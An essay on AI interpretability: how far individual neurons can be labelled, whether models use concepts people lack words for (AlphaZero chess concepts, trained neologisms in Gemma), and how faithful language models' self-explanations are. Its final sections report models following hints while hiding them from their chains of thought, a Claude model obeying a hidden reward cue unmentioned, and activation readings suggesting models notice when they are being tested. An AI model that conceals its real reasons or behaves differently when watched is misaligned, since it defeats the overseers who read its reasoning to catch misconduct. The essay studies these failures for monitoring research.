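Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability products. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives the company's valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion. The essay is not simply a defense of the company's earlier work, though. Goodfire had released an interface for steering the language model Llama 3 with sparse autoencoder features, but had deprecated it by February 2026, according to a note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

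### Replies and further tests

An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, was enthusiastic too, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what that implies.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that clear labels for individual neurons would fully explain a model. He says a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, too many to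 check by hand. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* had similarly questioned whether even a very large catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and argue more cautiously that a neuron's *important* activations have a few functions that people can describe briefly. One neuron in their appendix responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

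They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They then tested labels written by AI agents in several ways:

- A language model that had only the label could tell, with 95% accuracy, passages that activated the neuron from random text.
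- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the label. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- From the label, a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

The second test is the most informative. Random text is easy to reject, so even a vague label can pass the first test. The third shows only that the label describes something that activates the neuron. In the second, the label stands in for the neuron while the model runs, so errors in the label affect the model's output. All of this applies best to strong activations. A 2.9% rise in average error is modest, but it could hide a large change in rare cases, which are often the cases safety researchers and refused applicants care about.

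A neuron that seems polysemantic from its activations can have a single, consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is involved in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John". An automatic label based on when the neuron activates did not mention John.

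Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a neuron may have different meanings in different contexts but only one in the context that somebody needs to explain. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

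A network could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because there is more need to compress information in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons share a stream of only 1,600 numbers. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but might still need other tools to read the stream.

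A pseudonymous study of 23 open models suggests that the number of neurons involved will remain a problem in any case. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word fragment if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the labels of those 286,000 neurons would take about 33 days for a single word fragment.

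The same study found that Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The study did not test whether labels are accurate, so it does not contradict Cammarata's 90% figure.

Cammarata expects size to help, since neurons in larger models respond to a narrower range of inputs, and each neuron that researchers understand constrains the explanations of those around it. AI agents can also do much of the reading. A person who wants to understand a single behaviour may need far fewer labels. At ten seconds a label, she could read the labels for a circuit of 100 neurons, like those Arora and colleagues traced, in about 17 minutes. She would still need evidence that each label holds for the inputs she cares about, and that the neurons left out of the circuit do not change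 the model's answer.

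## What if a system uses concepts that people have no words for?

Researchers label neurons and features in ordinary English. If a network relies on a distinction that people don't make, even the best English label may be only roughly right. Been Kim, the Google researcher behind concept activation vectors, pictures this problem as two overlapping sets, H for the concepts people have and M for those a machine has. The part of M outside H contains the machine-only concepts.

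In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect a system's concepts to differ from human ones even where the two seem to overlap. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the unit responds to exactly what people mean by sentiment, and think the familiar name discourages researchers from looking for differences.

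Their example of a machine-only concept comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished him and the commentators. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that made the move good, but nobody has yet worked out what that pattern was.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people need neologisms, or new words, to understand AI. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but is specific enough to be informative, as "doomscroll" is. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. They think a full account of a network's circuits is too specific in the same way. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too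 vague to help anyone judge how far to trust the program.

### Four arguments against new words

Hewitt and colleagues disagree with those who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. They point out that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can transform a model's response. They also argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they will do things people don't know how to do. But a system can be superhuman without using unfamiliar concepts, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

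There is also evidence that AI and human concepts overlap considerably. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that had never seen a human game. But this does not show how many other concepts AlphaZero has. Even if all large models came to use the same concepts, they might all converge on a distinction that people lack, as Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*.

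A second view is that existing words are enough, because a long description can always replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say it would be like describing a house every time you wanted to mention one, and that people could not easily form combinations such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not support the stronger claim in their title, because someone who has the long description can already understand the concept.

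Other researchers would rather have a complete map of a model's circuits. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worm's map doesn't show what each connection does, whereas engineers can read every weight in a network and repeat any experiment. Their conclusion that a complete map doesn't guarantee understanding still seems right, as the case of the loan network shows.

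The last view is that the ideal explanation would involve no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody wants an explanation in terms of the atoms in the chips. That is true, but people who study circuits already ignore the atoms, so the reply doesn't show that words are a better level of explanation than circuits. Detailed work on mechanisms can also produce the new words that Hewitt and colleagues want. For example, McCracken and colleagues introduced the term "approximate coset" after examining the units of networks that do modular addition.

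### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that only machines use, because people have studied the game for centuries and programs now play it far better than people do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to people in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

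AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. They looked for a v such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

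at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on a rejected line. For example, if three activations are (4, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one, the direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition, with 4 against 1. So does (1, 0, −1), with 2 against −2. To narrow the choice, the researchers compared the preferred line with many rejected ones and favoured directions with few nonzero entries. They also reversed the condition to find concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, such as the loss of a piece.

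They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Concepts that explain these different choices are probably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

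- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activation that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and then from those that its own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

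Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter shows that a concept is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. It can't rule out that some human players know the concept, because players may know ideas they rarely use.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles were based on the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

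| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, and White could later give up the queen for a knight and bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

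Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. If improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the changes they describe imply a standard error of about 0.3 or more, so the result is less certain than they report.

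A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they doubt the second because players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. In their own experiment, the earlier version of AlphaZero trained on the puzzles for one concept and also improved on unrelated positions, by more than a version trained on random positions. Some of what it learned was therefore not specific to the concept, and the same may be true of the grandmasters. Researchers could test this by asking equally strong players to study AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles and then take the same final test.

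The published paper calls the study a proof of concept. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), went further, describing AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The scores support the more limited claim that very strong players may be able to pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a handful of examples.

Nobody in the study had to put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues describe them only loosely. They say, for instance, that the concept in the bishop puzzle involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving the positions of one's own pieces, but they admit that it is unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common for AlphaZero. So if the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it without a word for it or a definition.

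### Training one new word

With a language model, researchers can introduce a new word directly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a method for this. A language model has an embedding for each word or word fragment, a list of numbers that represents it in the model's first layer. The method works as follows:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
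2. Collect questions that end with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and pair them with answers that show some target behaviour, such as brevity.
3. Adjust the new word's embedding until the model favours those answers over its usual ones, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put its description in place of the word and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

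Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with seven behaviours on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They measured how far a word or description moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training answers:

gap closed = (new score − usual score) ÷ (training score − usual score)

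Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, for example, and the training answers for brevity averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of this gap, bringing the average down to about 55 words.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
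| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The single synonyms did much worse, and their average depends heavily on "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for one-sentence answers. The other six synonyms closed 15% on average.

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, but a description can pass this test and still be inaccurate. The training answers for the "wrong answers" behaviour contained factual errors, while the description that scored 127% suggests replying with a random word or a random string of characters, which is also wrong but in a different way. The test checks whether a description produces the behaviour that the researchers measure, not whether it captures everything that the word does.

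A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also contributed to the descriptions by turning Gemma's answers to 12 questions into one instruction. Gemini may have picked up some of the behaviour from the way Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma used the word often in its answers.

All seven behaviours are human concepts, so the experiment shows that the method works when researchers already know the right answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had come closer to a machine-only concept in their earlier paper. They had a Gemma model rate its own answers and trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In one case, they asked for the opposite kind of answer on how to make tiramisu, and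 the model refused on safety grounds. This fits Gemma's ratings, since refusals often got the lowest scores, but the researchers could have learned that from the ratings alone.

In the later paper, researchers also trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday concept for this. Using the word produced such an answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead.

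### A "lack" answer

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers. Gemma falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then wrote "Repeat." The same phrase reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

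They call such words machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects on a model. "Unrivaled" is another example, because asking Gemma for an unrivaled answer made it more flattering. Some of these connections may make more sense to people than the name suggests. Someone who had to guess what a "lack answer" was might well try leaving things out. But few people who wanted a short answer would think to ask for a "lack answer".

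Asking for a "record" answer, one of the other synonyms Gemma gave for one-sentence answers, made almost no difference, which suggests that not just any odd word would have shortened the answers. The effect on Gemini shows that the association is not unique to Gemma. But Google developed both models, and similar training could explain why they share it.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats new words mainly as a way to change a model's behaviour by training few parameters. In the original method, the model can take a new word as input but cannot produce it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that allow the model to produce the word, and uses questions about the target trait as well as requests for it. This makes the new word more like an ordinary word, which people can both use and define. It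 also makes the model's descriptions weaker evidence, because the researchers have trained the word on questions of that kind. Hewitt and colleagues were impressed that Gemma could describe a word without such training.

### Control without understanding

Someone can use the word "lack" to shorten Gemma's answers without knowing why it works. On Nyrup and Robinson's view, she understands the word well enough for that purpose. But she could not say whether it has other effects, such as making the model leave out safety warnings.

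Pierucci and colleagues draw a similar distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers may be able to locate a pattern of activations, measure when it appears and predict the effects of changing it, yet still be unable to say what it represents. A new word gives people a convenient name to combine with other words, but it does not supply the meaning, just as numbering feature 9731 in GPT-2 small did not make that feature intelligible.

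The grandmasters' final test is a better measure of understanding, since they had to apply the concept to positions they had not seen. Researchers could test new words the same way, by showing people answers that a model gave with and without the word, then asking them to sort a new set. If people could do this for the word trained on Gemma's ratings, they would have learned something about what Gemma rates highly, even if they could not define the word.

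### Could some concepts be beyond teaching?

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference too. AlphaZero's ideas seem harder, but some people may be able to learn them from examples. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

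They argue mathematically that there is plenty of room for distinctions that people have no words for. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to pick out a set of those states, a number with 309 digits, so there are far more possible distinctions than short descriptions. If activations could take infinitely many values, some distinctions would have no finite description.

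Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and play no part in what a model does. The argument is also limited because a real network's code and weights determine every distinction it uses, so each one has a finite description. That description may be far too long for a person to take in, but this is the problem Suzuki and Wang describe, and it would arise even if every step involved a familiar idea.

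Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models use such distinctions, but existing methods are poorly suited to this. Probes find only the concepts that people look for, and researchers tend to judge features by whether they can name them. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers first look for stable patterns that change the model's output when altered, and only then try to name them. A pattern would be a candidate for a concept without a human name if it stayed the same across many contexts but every attempt to label it gave a different or unsatisfactory answer.

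They imagine a pattern in a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that does not resolve as expected, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" covers all three, but the model might be using a more precise concept.

Failing to label a concept doesn't prove that people can't understand it. The cat-and-car neuron looked like a jumble for years before Cammarata proposed that it detects V shapes. A plausible label could also hide a concept that only the machine uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that a language model may give a fluent name to a purely statistical pattern, and that another language model may then approve the name, even though no person would recognise the concept.

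Whether people can learn a concept also depends on who they are and how they are taught. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. They imagine a chess program that talks to a player, identifies what he has not understood and sets him puzzles to teach it. With this help, a club player might eventually learn ideas that a champion picks up from four examples. Kim and colleagues warn that this relies on the model's cooperation, and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching.

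The AlphaZero study can't show how many concepts even a good teacher would fail to teach, because its filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and its pupils were among the best players in the world.

The bank's engineer might find a pattern in the loan network that reliably raises risk scores and that nobody can yet name. She could tell the regulator which applicants it affects and by how much, and the regulator could check whether they mostly come from one district. But applicants would still have no reason they could understand or dispute, and the bank would have to decide whether to keep using the network to refuse people on such grounds.

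## Can a language model explain its own behaviour?

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain English. These self-explanations are easier to understand than other explanations of AI, since nobody has to read a graph or label a feature first. It is still unclear how faithfully they describe the process that produced the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. But they had also traced the calculation with an attribution graph, which showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9,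 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanations of its arithmetic differ from its actual method because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. Its training did not require the explanations to match the method.

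### False, or true at another level?

The model described a procedure, which is a claim at Marr's algorithmic level. The school method and the two paths are the same at the computational level, because both return the sum, but that doesn't make the model's account of its procedure true.

That claim is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same step in quite different texts. In one, the model had to give the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model answered 1998.

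The carried 1 is doubtful because the tens digit depends on it in the school method, but on the rough estimate in the traced calculation. The two procedures should therefore go wrong on different sums. A pupil who forgets to carry makes mistakes only on sums that need a carry, while a model that uses the two paths can get any sum wrong if its estimate is too far out. For example, if it estimated 36 + 59 as 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 95.

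The account therefore seems to be false as a description of the procedure. However, the graph captures only part of what the model computed, so the model may have carried a 1 in the part that is missing. An interchange intervention could test for this. Even if the account is false, it would be a good explanation for a child who wants to check the sum, but not for an engineer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong.

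### Reasons before and after the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The model takes its own text as input when it produces the next word, so the written steps can influence the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to work this way, often write long chains of thought separately from the answer the user sees.

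The steps a model writes out in its chain of thought can influence its answer, but they don't always. When Anthropic's researchers studied a model finding the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought was faithful, in that features for the square root of 64 were active inside the model at the intermediate step. For the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that would lead to that answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put mistakes into them, and the models often gave the same answers.

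### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Tracing a long chain of thought through a model's internals is laborious, so researchers usually test it by changing the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models followed hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models also left out hints they had used.

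*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated the test on three small open models. The hints were the professor's remark, a line of formatting code that contained the answer, and black squares that marked the answer. For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed the hint did not mention it.

They do not conclude that all these chains were unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across the network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, but an incomplete account is not necessarily false. To support this, they ran two other tests on the chains that had failed.

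The first test replaces the model's whole chain of thought with three dots. A chain passes if the answer changes, because that means it was contributing to the answer. In many settings over 20% of the chains passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the second test, researchers train the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning, then check whether its answer changes when it writes no reasoning. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains contained a step that passed. But this test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, and those are roughly the chains that fail the first test. The two tests therefore measure almost opposite things, and few chains could pass both.

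Zaman and Srivastava also measured how often at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference with the other hints. They take the rise in mentions with more attempts as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, and a user normally sees only one chain.

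Whether an omission misleads people depends on what they asked. According to Miller, people usually have a contrastive question in mind, which here is why the model gave this answer rather than its earlier one. The hint caused that change, so a chain of thought that leaves it out may be accurate about everything else and still fail to answer the question.

The result also depends on where researchers look for a mention of the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The models therefore acknowledged the hint in about a third of visible answers, but in nearly nine in ten cases when the chain of thought is also counted. The share of cases with a mention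 only in the chain of thought was 19.6% for one model and 94.7% for another.

These figures look far better than Zaman and Srivastava's, but Young tested larger reasoning models with different hints and searched for keywords. A keyword shows that the model mentioned the hint, but not that it admitted relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. On the same data, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the chains faithful, while an automatic procedure based partly on keyword patterns rated 82.6% faithful.

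Such omissions matter most to people who read chains of thought to catch a model doing something it should not. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests look for failures, and they become less useful as models learn to ignore the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions taken from seven datasets, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Then they took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two respects, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted the answer to this second case, once without the explanation and once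 with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, all 18 models' explanations helped the observers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%, so at best they corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The explanations fell short partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained 77.8%, whereas that model's explanations gave a gain of only 35.6%.

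Depending on the model, about 5–15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on such dilemmas, at 6.0% on average, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8%.

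Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanations contained anything that only the model could supply. They replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that the models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but other models, which had only the question and the answer, could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit.

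The study covers yes-or-no questions about tidy records. The models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and the observers were language models, not people. The score is also an average, which doesn't help someone who receives one of the misleading explanations.

### One explanation, several verdicts

Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess an application. The model's chain of thought discusses the applicant's income and debts and recommends a refusal, but with an address across the river it would have recommended approval. Each test answers a different question about this chain of thought:

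| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does it mention what changed the answer? | Unfaithful, because it leaves out the address |
| Does the answer change if dots replace it? | Faithful, if the remarks about debt helped to produce the refusal |
| Does it help an observer to predict related answers? | Faithful if the related applications differ mainly in income or debts, unfaithful if they differ in address |

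The regulator, who wants to know about districts, should use the first test, or the third with applications that differ in address.

None of the three tests would settle whether the model explained 36 + 59 correctly. There was no hint to mention, and the model gave its explanation after the answer, too late to affect it. An observer who can add already knows how the model will answer 36 + 60, so no explanation could improve the prediction. Only evidence from inside the network shows that the model's account of carrying the one is wrong.

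### Describing another model's activations

Researchers have begun to train language models to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they know, such as which words came just before or what the other model's instructions were. They can then ask it questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the other model recognises that it is being tested.

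However, a question can suggest its own answer, and oracles sometimes give fabricated answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to ask several times and keep an answer only if enough of the attempts agree. This removes random guesses but not mistakes the oracle makes every time. The paper also reports that, for one type of oracle, stated confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in its activations.

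*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations without asking the model questions. It trains two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error, but the activation is described in English instead of as a list of features. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

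This score does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point, and first trained the describing model on the resulting summaries. The descriptions still contained invented details, and the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly level throughout training. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single statements.

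*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the problem lies in the test, which scores a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. For example, a description might say that an activation appears on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second half could be removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without much effect on the score. Testing the second half would require suppressing the activation and checking whether the model breaks bad news more bluntly.

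Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this sort. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line in its instructions showing that even numbers would be rewarded. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much like the models that followed hints without saying so. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

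This is better evidence than the reconstruction score, because the edit predicted a change in behaviour. It shows that the activation affects the choice, but it does not establish the researchers' suggestion that the activation is a *belief* about the reward, since a record of the instructions might have the same effect. The result also depended on technical settings and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

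The descriptions are hardest to check where people most want them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised when its behaviour was being tested. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The share of transcripts fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But an activation that responds only to artificial wording would show the same pattern, and nobody has an independent record of what the model took the situation to be. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less carefully worded than the technical paper and states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Regulators who read only the announcement might treat the descriptions as testimony.

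### Should people and models meet the same standard?

People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain themselves using general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Claude's account of carrying fits this description well, as does the finding that one model can explain another's answer almost as usefully as the model that gave it.

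*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reviews the later evidence. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. They worded these reasons much as they did reasons for real choices. The experimenters could tell which reasons were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

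Self-reports can still be informative. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which cannot show which of their own mental processes any one person had access to. A 2021 study of choice blindness found that false feedback misled people more when the internal evidence for their decision was weak, so their reports drew partly on that evidence.

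Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly reliably what they are attending to during a task, but have to infer why they reached a decision. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can report that she carried a 1, but she probably can't say how she knew that 6 + 9 is 15. A model's chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, and an explanation it gives after the answer is more like a justification. The parallel is imperfect. A review of 94 studies found that thinking aloud made no detectable difference to people's accuracy on average, whereas models answer more questions correctly when they write out their steps, so the writing can be part of how a model reaches its answer.

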